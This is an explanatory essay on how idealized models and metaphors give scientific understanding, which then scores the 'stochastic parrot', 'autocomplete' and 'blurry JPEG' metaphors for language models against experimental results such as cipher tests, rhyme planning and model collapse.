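De Regt thinks that understanding depends on scientists' skills. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposes that a theory is *intelligible* to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Whether a theory is intelligible can change over time and differ between groups of scientists. According to *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt holds that scientists value different qualities in a theory, and that their skills determine which qualities make it intelligible to them.

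The picture of a gas as tiny moving particles does well on this test, because it lets us predict how the gas will behave without any arithmetic. If we heat the gas, the particles move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. If we squeeze it, the pressure also rises, because more particles hit each patch of wall every second. We can even see that if the particles attract each other, the pressure will be lower than the simple law predicts, because particles near the wall are pulled back toward the rest and hit it less hard.

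The water analogy is intelligible in this sense to only some people. An engineer can see at once that two pipes side by side carry more water than one. Most of the students whom Gentner and Gentner taught could not say what two reservoirs would do, so the analogy was not intelligible to them, even though water is familiar.

A theory can be intelligible but wrong. Bill could easily see the consequences of his gas pedal theory, and some of them were false. De Regt's kind of understanding doesn't require truth, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*. But Potochnik observes in *Abandoning Veritism* that both sides of the debate agree there must be some requirement of truth or accuracy, and differ over what it is.

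De Regt has also studied metaphors outside physics. In *Metaphors as tools for understanding in science communication among experts*, Smedinga, Cienki and de Regt argue that giving people facts isn't enough to improve public understanding of science. They compare how experts use metaphors with each other and with laypeople. According to Radboud University, their case study consists of specialist and popular articles on epigenetics, the study of changes in how genes work that leave the DNA sequence unchanged.

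People often call these changes "switches" that turn genes on and off. A biologist who uses the word knows that many of them raise or lower a gene's activity by degrees, but a newspaper reader may infer that a gene is always either on or off. The same metaphor can therefore be a good tool for the biologist and a poor one for the newspaper reader, as de Regt's view would suggest. But Smedinga and colleagues studied articles rather than their readers, so they didn't measure how much laypeople learn from such metaphors.

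### Does the falsehood do any of the work?

Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa agree that idealizations are useful but deny that the false part deserves any credit for the understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue for this in three steps:

1. The idealization makes calculations easier or draws attention to something.
2. A more accurate model could give us the same knowledge with more effort.
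3. The idealization gives us that knowledge only where it approximates the more accurate model.

For the second step, they point to the virial equation, which adds corrections to the ideal gas law:

PV / NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + ...

B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for groups of three, and so on. If all the corrections are zero, we get the ideal gas law. We can estimate the first correction for our carbon dioxide by rewriting the van der Waals equation in this form, which gives about −0.4% at 25 liters and −21% at half a liter. So anyone with the virial equation can work out that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas without pretending that they don't exist. They can also work out when ignoring interactions would mislead us.

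Sullivan and Khalifa expect some to reply that people would be less likely to notice this without the idealization. They ask us to imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that the molecules are a community that has banished Einstein. The story would help these people, but we wouldn't credit it with any value as knowledge.

Their argument applies easily to electricity. Ohm's law answers the same questions about batteries and resistors as the water analogy, which gives correct answers only where water obeys the same relations. The analogy is right about these shared relations but wrong to depict water moving through the wire.

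Elgin answers that more accuracy can make us understand less. We assume that what people tell us is relevant, so a person who uses the virial equation for a thin gas will wonder what the extra terms are for, even if a physicist says to ignore them. Elgin also thinks that details can hide some patterns. For example, scientists can treat the water just before a drop breaks off from a tap as a vertical line and ignore gravity. This model explains why drops of different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Someone who calculated every detail of every drop might never notice the similarity.

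Sullivan and Khalifa also reply to this kind of objection by distinguishing understanding a model, which they call its *legibility*, from understanding the world. The ideal gas law is more legible than the virial equation, but so are many crackpot theories. They accept that scientists can't learn anything about the world from a model they can't understand, but deny that this makes legibility itself valuable as knowledge.

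An experiment probably couldn't settle this disagreement. Suppose we gave one group of students the ideal gas law and another the virial equation, and the first group answered more questions about thin gases. Both sides would have expected that result. Elgin could say that the simpler law helped the students see the pattern, and Sullivan and Khalifa could say that it was easier to read. The disagreement hardly matters to a teacher choosing between the equations.

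Khalifa earlier argued for non-factivism himself, using the same equations, as one of the philosophers who worked with Doyle and Egan. He assumed then that making calculation easier and drawing attention to the right things count toward knowledge, but he later rejected that assumption. One example from the earlier work is harder to dismiss. If physicists treat liquid helium as a gas of quantum particles that don't interact, they can calculate that it should change into a new state at 3.3 K. Real helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at 2.17 K. The model correctly predicts that a change occurs, even though helium atoms in a liquid interact strongly and the assumption that they don't isn't even approximately true.

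Sullivan and Khalifa could answer that the model succeeds because of a part that is true, the quantum rules for identical particles, which real helium also obeys. The example is also weaker evidence of prediction, because physicists had already observed the change when Fritz London proposed this explanation in 1938.

A model can even be useful because its prediction fails. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that in a perfect market without taxes, a company's value would not depend on how much of its money it had borrowed. In real markets it does, so economists compare the model with more realistic ones to find out which conditions, such as taxes, make the difference. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that only data can show which differences matter, and that economists have found the effect of debt in company data without using the idealized model.

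More recently, Potochnik has argued that philosophers should stop treating the truth requirement as the default, without claiming to have shown that it is untenable. Scientists keep using the ideal gas law when better equations are available, and they use different models of the same gas for different purposes. Potochnik thinks this is easier to explain if departures from truth are valuable in themselves. But scientists would also keep using the simpler law if it were merely convenient, as Sullivan and Khalifa claim, so this evidence doesn't strongly favor either side.

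Other replies defend the role of truth in understanding. *The truth about better understanding?* argues that a strictly factive theory can account for Elgin's examples, including false theories that led to better ones. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* proposes a compromise in which Elgin's falsehoods are valuable as a means to understanding but don't provide it by themselves.

### Simplified explanations of AI systems

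Some of these philosophers have applied the debate to machine learning. Developers often can't say how a trained AI system reached a decision, so researchers in *explainable AI* try to produce explanations that people can follow. One common method fits a simple formula to the system's decisions about cases similar to the one being explained, such as loan applicants with slightly different incomes. The formula is easy to read, but the system doesn't use it to make decisions.

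Critics object that such explanations are false, disagree with each other and are open to manipulation. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using opaque systems for high-stakes decisions, because explanations of them "must be wrong". In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) replies that scientists have never required their models to be strictly true, so falsehood alone isn't a good reason to reject an explanation. The task is to separate legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations.

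Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, also compares these explanations to idealizations. He argues that a simplified model can help people understand an AI system adequately even if it doesn't match the system perfectly or compute its answers in a similar way. He is replying to the worry that the explanations are mere rationalizations, and his argument doesn't show that any particular explanation is good.

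### Knowing where the model fails

These philosophers disagree about falsehood, but their views suggest two conditions for learning from a false model. The first is being able to derive consequences from it. This is de Regt's test, and Elgin likewise describes models as things to reason with rather than look at. Sullivan and Khalifa accept that scientists must find a model legible to learn from it, but they don't require every reader to be able to draw inferences from it.

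The second is knowing where the model fails. Elgin thinks people need to know which inferences a model supports and which it doesn't. Strevens requires the idealization to concern something that makes no difference to the question. Sullivan and Khalifa require it to agree closely enough with a more accurate model. All three conditions rule out using the ideal gas law to calculate the exact pressure in the half-liter bottle, but allow using it at 25 liters.

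Physicists can check this because they have better equations and can measure the pressure. People who learn a science from an analogy usually have no such equations or measurements. For example, the water analogy correctly suggests that a thicker wire carries more current. But doubling the diameter of a pipe lets through sixteen times as much water at the same pressure, if the water flows smoothly, while doubling the diameter of a wire lets through only four times as much current at the same voltage. A student couldn't tell from the pipe that the answer for the wire is different.

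## "Stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete": what next-word metaphors predicted about language models

Phones suggest the next word as people type a message. Large language models also produce text one piece at a time, so many people describe chatbots as a very powerful autocomplete. Others call them "stochastic parrots", which repeat what they have heard without understanding it. Researchers have drawn predictions from ideas like these since at least 2020, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

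### How to score a metaphor

In hindsight, almost anything a chatbot does can seem to fit a metaphor. Once we know that chatbots make things up, it seems obvious that a parrot would. A fairer method has three steps:

1. Date the prediction. It counts only if somebody made it before the outcome was known.
2. Ask whether it follows from the metaphor. Parrots repeat what they hear, so we should expect a parrot-like model to repeat its training text. We have no reason to expect it to use a lot of electricity, even if the person who thought of the parrot also predicted that.
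3. Count what the metaphor leaves open. If its supporters would have accepted either result, the result is no evidence for it.

Suppose people who think of a language model as autocomplete are 90% sure it will fail at some task, while people with a rival picture put the chance of failure at 30%. A failure would triple the odds that the autocomplete picture is the right one (0.9/0.3), and a success would cut them to a seventh (0.1/0.7). If both groups put the chance of failure at 60%, neither result would change the odds.

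### An octopus and a bear

The argument behind "stochastic parrot" first appeared in a story about an octopus. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

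The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A suspects nothing. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects the form to something outside language. The octopus has access only to form, and so does a language model, which they define as any system trained only to predict strings of text. They conclude that such a system can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They also claim that it would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it can't connect its words to the world. We can check this second claim because it is about performance.

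Bender and Koller tried two examples on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One of the model's suggestions for dealing with the bear was to punch it and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM".

That prediction was clear but wrong. In May 2020, weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. Brown and colleagues report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it got every two-digit addition problem in their test right when the prompt included worked examples.

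It is less clear how much this counts against the octopus story. Bender and Koller regarded arithmetic as a world outside language, to which a model would have to connect its words. If they were right, GPT-3 either made that connection from text alone or could add without it. If arithmetic is just another pattern in text, the octopus could have learned it too, and the prediction did not follow from the story.

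The prediction about the bear is harder to score. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but they have learned from far more text than the messages between two people, including advice from people who have met bears. Bender and Koller can't use that difference to defend their prediction, because they said the amount of text was irrelevant.

Another of their examples has never been properly tested. They imagined a model that learns from all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and then has to run a program and give its output without ever having seen what any program does. But as they acknowledge, real code includes tests that list inputs with their correct outputs, and a model could conceivably learn from these what programs do. So today's models can't show whether the prediction was right.

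### What the parrot's authors meant

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to occur together but "without any reference to meaning".

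A real parrot mostly repeats phrases it has heard, so it could never answer a new question, but a system that stitches pieces together can produce sentences nobody has written before. People who hear only the name "stochastic parrot" may therefore expect much less of a language model than people who have read the definition.

Much of the paper is about risks. The table compares some of them with the definition and with what researchers already knew.

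| Risk described in 2021 | Does it follow from the definition? | Was there evidence by 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text that is wrong | Yes | Yes, from machine translation |
| Private information repeated from training data | Yes | Yes, researchers had extracted some |
| Prejudices repeated from training data | Yes | Yes |
| Extremists using generated text to recruit people | No, it depends on what people do | Researchers had shown that it was possible |
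| Heavy energy use | No | Yes |

The first three risks have all persisted, which counts in favor of the metaphor. But researchers had already seen examples of them, so the prediction was mainly that larger models would have the same problems.

Some mistakes GPT-4 made two years later look very much like a stochastic parrot's. When it was asked to decode a message about a doctor of humanities who founded a university and a newspaper, it answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The answer was fluent but wrong, and it was copied from a text that certainly appeared many times in the model's training data.

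The paper also claims that language models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This claim is hard to test because the paper gives no independent way to identify those tasks. We could say that a task requires meaning when one model fails at it, then say that manipulating form was enough when a later model succeeds.

### A proof that nobody had written

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of the idea that models only repeat text, because there is no solution to repeat. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry, in a single attempt in May 2026. In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results.

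The exponential time hypothesis is about puzzles with many yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find out whether any set of answers satisfies every condition. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible sets, so 100 variables give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially. Some methods are faster than trying every set of answers, but if the hypothesis were true, even these would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for *n* variables, where c is some fixed number above zero.

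The refutations show that the exponent can grow more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal version of its Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI announced its refutation ten days later, along with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the computer-checked statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. The algorithm has no practical use because it tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions).

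No model could have copied this proof from its training data, so the result rules out the version of the parrot metaphor in which a model repeats text it has seen. A system that only continued the existing literature would more likely have written another paper that assumed the hypothesis was true.

It is weaker evidence against the parrot that stitches pieces together, since every proof consists of familiar symbols and many familiar steps. But "haphazardly" is hard to defend when every step passes a check. And if stitching can refute a hypothesis that many experts relied on, we can no longer use the definition to say what a language model can't do.

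### Does performance settle what a model means?

Defenders of the parrot metaphor can reply that even an impressive proof doesn't show that a model means anything by it. Bender and Koller cite the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a person who speaks no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. The answers seem to come from someone who understands Chinese, although neither the person nor the library does.

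Bender and Koller offered such a reply for translation. They noted that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as other systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Given that reply, how well a model translates can't count for or against the claim about meaning.

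The claim could still be true, and whether a chatbot means what it writes may matter for deciding who is responsible when it gives bad advice. But much of the dispute is about how to define understanding. If understanding is the ability to draw correct conclusions about new cases, a model that finds new proofs has some understanding of mathematics. Bender and Koller define it as working out what a speaker intends from the words, and a proof doesn't test that directly. Even if their reply is right, the predictions about performance, such as the one about three plus five, were wrong.

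A second reply is that the argument was only about systems that learn from text alone. Bender and Koller say it doesn't apply to models with further training on tasks such as reading comprehension, or to models that also learn from other data about the world, such as photographs. This is a fair defense of the 2020 argument, but most current chatbots have had further training of some kind, so anyone who uses the defense has to stop applying the argument to those chatbots.

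### Ciphers with improbable answers

Next-word prediction can also lead to much more precise expectations. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked what kinds of mistakes we should expect from a system that developers trained mainly to predict text from the internet. ("Autoregression" here means predicting each word from the ones before it.) They made three predictions:

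- Models will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.
- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are equally difficult.
- The probability of the question will sometimes matter too, but less than that of the answer.

They expected this even for tasks in which probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode it, you move each letter back, whether or not the message is a sensible sentence.

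To vary the probability of the answers, McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled the words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

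We can see why by using Bayes' rule, as McCoy and colleagues do:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The second term on the right, how common the answer is as text, can affect the result only if the decoder is imperfect, because a perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a probability of zero in the first term. One test sentence was about names that were "chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 answered "changed" instead of "chanted". The two words differ by one letter in the cipher, where "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq".

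Suppose that, by the model's estimate, the code is 100 times as likely if the word is "chanted" as if it is "changed", but "changed" is 1,000 times as common in such a sentence. The odds in favor of "changed" are then 1,000 × 1/100 = 10, so the model wrongly answers "changed". If the model were better at decoding, so that the code favored "chanted" by a factor of 100,000, the odds would be 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/100, and it would correctly answer "chanted". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' mistakes should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models carry it out.

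The pattern wasn't limited to ciphers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, report these results for GPT-4:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

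GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. Websites mostly use shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the last because people in online forums hide spoilers with it. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right with each of these shifts, and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

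People decoding by hand would probably also make more mistakes with shuffled words, because they couldn't use the meaning of the sentence to catch errors. But someone who can undo a shift of 13 can also undo a shift of 12, so the results for common and rare tasks are better evidence that GPT-4 wasn't decoding as a person would.

These predictions score well. They follow from how developers train the models and could easily have failed. The 2023 paper presented the predictions and the results for two models together, so readers can't be sure which came first. But the 2024 paper added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, which all came out after the predictions. Most results followed the same pattern, though Claude 3 could also decode some of the rare shifts, and Gemini got none of the cipher messages right.

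McCoy and colleagues predict only that some tasks will be harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them. They also point out that any system that learns from the statistics of text would probably show similar effects, so the results don't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

### Testing the prediction on reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to work through problems in a long series of written steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 was much better than earlier models but still showed the effect, decoding only 47% of the least probable messages compared with 92% of the most probable ones.

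The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. When asked to form an acronym from the first letters of a list of words, o1 was right 100% of the time, and with the second letters, 99.9%. But it wrote far more steps for the second version, which suggests that the rare task was still harder for it. The difference in accuracy returned on more difficult problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order.

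McCoy and colleagues consider this consistent with their approach, since o1's training probably included both next-word prediction and reasoning. That is reasonable, but if the effect had vanished, they could have credited the reasoning and still called the result consistent. So the result is better evidence that the effect persisted than that their general approach is right.

Later cipher studies mostly agree. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that models decrypted familiar kinds of text best and did worse when the style changed. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate better instructions for models, which helped most with the rare shifts. This may be because the instructions included the step of going back to the other end of the alphabet when the letters ran out. If better instructions alone can improve the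 results, the models must already have had some of the ability.

The models in these studies are well behind the best current ones. If a model decodes every short message correctly, its accuracy doesn't vary between them, so researchers would have to use harder messages or count the steps the model writes, as they did when testing o1 on acronyms.

These experiments do not show that a model's most probable answer is its best one. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured how probable a model considered its own answer to a given question, rather than how common the answer is as text. Across the questions in a test, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. But when a model answered the same question several times, its more probable answers were not reliably better. Settings that pushed the model toward more probable text did not reliably improve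 its accuracy either.

### Choosing the rhyme first

People sometimes infer from "autocomplete" that a model that writes one word at a time can't plan ahead. In 2023, a well-known paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues attributed some of GPT-4's planning failures to next-word prediction. When researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, they similarly expected, initially, that it would write most of the line without much forethought and look for a rhyme only at the end.

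*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported in 2025 that this was wrong. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They could identify patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular words or ideas. The pattern for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

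That alone might have been a coincidence, since carrots bring rabbits to mind. So the researchers suppressed the pattern, and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they added the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. In each case the model changed the earlier words to suit the new ending, so it must have been using the chosen word as a goal while it wrote the rest of the line.

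This refutes the inference that a system that produces one word at a time can only consider one word at a time. It doesn't show that next-word prediction is a bad description of the model's early training, which may be what taught it to plan. Someone guessing each word of a rhyming poem will do better in the middle of a line if they have already thought about how the line will end.

The experiment tested only short rhymes in one model, so it doesn't show how far ahead models plan when they write an essay or a proof. But one clear example is enough to refute the claim that models can't plan at all.

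### Rewards for correct answers

Next-word prediction trains a model to match the text people write, including their mistakes. Suppose nine out of ten web pages get the answer to a question wrong. A model that predicts those pages as well as possible will give the wrong answer a 90% probability and the right one 10%.

With *reinforcement learning*, developers instead let the model try to solve problems and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. If it gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it scores highest by always giving the right answer, however rare that answer is on the web. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this shift from reducing prediction errors to earning rewards may explain much of o1's improvement.

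A model trained in this way still writes one piece of text at a time, so "autocomplete" remains a fair description of how it writes. But the term no longer describes everything developers trained the model to do. Like other single-cause explanations, it can be appealing even when there are several causes.

There is still a serious case for a view close to the "stochastic parrot" metaphor. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably rely on "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In this view, the written steps help a model retrieve something useful it has learned, much as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. Training with rewards helps most in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers.

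Some experiments fit this account. In one, 30% to 60% of the steps that models wrote on mathematics questions had little effect on their answers. In another, strings of dots worked in place of written steps. These results are also a problem for people who say that models reason just as humans do. Bubeck, who now works at OpenAI, told Quanta that the model that solved the unit distance problem was "reasoning like a human would". Someone who holds that view should expect a model to do worse without its reasoning steps.

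Kambhampati's account also suggests that models will fail when a problem needs many more steps than the examples they learned from. Researchers at Apple reported such failures in 2025, finding that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain difficulty. Bubeck replies that the cause was a quirk in how developers trained those models, and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. Researchers could test the two views by having both sides write down how many steps they expect current models to manage, then giving the models longer versions of the same puzzles.

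## "A blurry JPEG of the web": what the compression metaphor predicted

JPEG, a common format for digital photographs, makes files smaller by discarding detail that people seldom notice. In February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the chatbot to a JPEG in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023). Unlike most people who offer a metaphor, he also drew predictions from it and named a result that would mean it no longer applied.

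A row of eight pixels shows how this kind of compression works. Their brightness values are:

50, 52, 51, 51, 90, 91, 89, 90

*Lossless* compression stores the row in a shorter form that a computer can use to restore every number. *Lossy* compression gives up some accuracy to save more space. It might store only the average of each half, as "four pixels of 51, four of 90". The restored row looks almost the same, but nobody can recover the original numbers from it.

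### A photocopier that changed the numbers

Chiang begins with a German construction company whose workers copied the floor plan of a house in 2013. The three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy labeled all three as 14.13. To save space, the photocopier stored a single image for parts of the page that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as alike. The workers would have noticed smudged numbers, but the incorrect ones were legible.

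| Photocopier | Language model |
|---|---|
| Original page | Text on the web |
| Compressed file | The model's billions of numbers |
| Printed copy | The model's answers |
| Legible but wrong room area | Plausible but false answer |

Chiang then imagines someone about to lose internet access who has to fit the whole web onto a server with 1% of the space needed. A program that has discarded 99% of the text must make up much of what it gives back, so we should expect false answers. This explains the false answers well, but it doesn't count as a prediction, because people already knew that ChatGPT made things up.

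The photocopier is a better source for the analogy than the blurry picture in the title. Somebody who thinks of a blurry picture will expect vague answers, while the photocopier suggests precise, confident answers that are wrong. Chiang notes that the blur in ChatGPT's answers doesn't make them look less sharp, but people who hear only the title won't learn that.

A blurry picture also suggests that no detail survives intact, and Chiang wrote that anyone who looks for an exact sequence will only ever get an approximation. That was already wrong, since by 2021 researchers had extracted private information word for word from language models. The parrot metaphor is more accurate on this point. Compression also doesn't necessarily blur every detail equally. The photocopier reproduced the first room's label exactly.

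### What a prediction costs in bits

Language models have a much closer connection to compression than to photographs. If a model gives an outcome the probability *p*, the best possible code can record that outcome in about

log₂(1/p) bits

where a bit is a single 0 or 1. Take the last word of "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 1/1,024 needs 10 bits to record it, and a model that gives it 1/2 needs only 1. The costs of successive words add up, so the better a model predicts a text, the less space the text takes. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, training a model to predict the next piece of text minimizes exactly this total.

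But this compression is lossless. To restore a text, the computer runs the same model and uses the stored bits to pick out what actually came next. The loss in Chiang's metaphor arises because a chatbot has the model but not the stored bits, so it fills in something probable instead.

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data other than text. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a lossless image format. It reduced recordings of speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. A blurry copy of some web pages would be little help in compressing pixels, so the model must have learned something more general about how to continue a pattern.

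These figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion adjustable numbers, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. But the model takes up 14 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed text together are about 14 times as large as the original text.

Many researchers think that good compression requires some understanding. Marcus Hutter, who worked on the study with Delétang, has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia without loss. According to Chiang, the zip format reduces it to about 300 megabytes, and the record in early 2023 was 115. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) notes that models that compress text better also tend to do better on other tasks.

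### A million sums

Chiang's main evidence that ChatGPT lacks understanding was its poor arithmetic. GPT-3, the model behind it, almost always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only 10% of five-digit problems right, and it didn't seem to carry the 1. Chiang concluded that it had a superficial approximation of arithmetic and had never learned the rules.

The failure was already known, but the metaphor implied that models of this kind would keep missing the rules. *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium* remarks that this argument aged badly, though developers first had to add written reasoning steps and tools. A model that passes a sum to a calculator hasn't shown that it knows the rules of addition. But models have since proved new results in mathematics, which is hard to do with a superficial approximation.

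The essay also explains why compression doesn't predict the failure. Chiang points out that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program.

Suppose a file contains a million sums, each adding two five-digit numbers. Each answer lies between 20,000 and 199,998, so there are 179,999 possibilities. A program that treats them all as equally likely needs log₂(179,999) ≈ 17.5 bits for each answer, or about 2.2 megabytes in total. A program that can add gives every right answer a probability of 1, so it needs log₂(1) = 0 bits for each. It only has to store the rule for addition, which takes a few lines of code, and it can also solve sums that aren't in the file.

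"Compression" therefore describes both GPT-3, which had stored something cruder than the rule, and a model that has learned to add. Because the word doesn't specify how much a model recovers, neither result is evidence for the metaphor. Chiang expected failure because he compared the model to a blurry JPEG. A JPEG stores an approximation of what was in front of the camera, and nobody expects it to contain rules for producing other correct pictures.

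### Copies of copies

Chiang also warned that the web would become a blurrier version of itself as people published more text written by language models. He compared this to making photocopies of photocopies. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a small model from Meta in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations.

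They measured the results by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between for each piece of text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 32 corresponds to 5 bits per piece. The model trained on real articles scored 34. Later generations trained without any of the original articles scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

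Shumailov and colleagues call this *model collapse*. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one article in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each model learns from 1,000 articles generated by the previous one. Even if a model reproduces the frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of its articles mentions the fact. The next model then cannot learn it. This is more like the photocopier replacing two room labels with a copy of a third than like a picture getting blurrier all over.

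The decline was only minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested keeping all of it. They trained small models on simple children's stories, then in each round either replaced the stories with generated ones or added the generated ones to the existing stories. The models' predictions got steadily worse when the stories were replaced, but stayed as good or improved when stories were added. The amount of text doesn't explain this, because models also got worse, though more slowly, on entirely generated datasets that grew at the same rate.

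Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analyzed a much simpler kind of model mathematically. In generation *i*, replacing the data adds a constant amount of error, using a growing but entirely generated dataset adds an amount proportional to 1/i, and keeping everything adds at most an amount proportional to 1/i². If the error in the first generation is 1, the totals are approximately:

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
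|---|---|---|
| Replaced each time | 10 | 100 |
| Entirely generated, but growing | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Everything kept | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 |

The last total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

The language models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. The result was also less clear for images. A program that generated faces still got slowly worse when the researchers kept all the data, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

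Chiang's prediction was right for the case he described, in which each copy replaces the last. It follows at least partly from the mapping, because later copies can't recover what an earlier one lost. Whether they lose more each time depends on the method, since averaging the eight pixels a second time would change nothing. The prediction is less convincing for the web as a whole, where new text mostly joins the old pages instead of replacing them.

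### Developers who train on model output

In the essay, Chiang predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep text by language models out of the training data for GPT-4. He wrote that this would confirm that the metaphor was useful. If models began to produce output as good as their input, the analogy would "no longer be applicable", but he suspected that this would take a major breakthrough.

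OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it assembled the data for GPT-4, so outsiders can't check the prediction directly. Even if it came true, it would be weak evidence for the metaphor, because anyone who thought ChatGPT made too many mistakes would have predicted the same thing without thinking of JPEGs.

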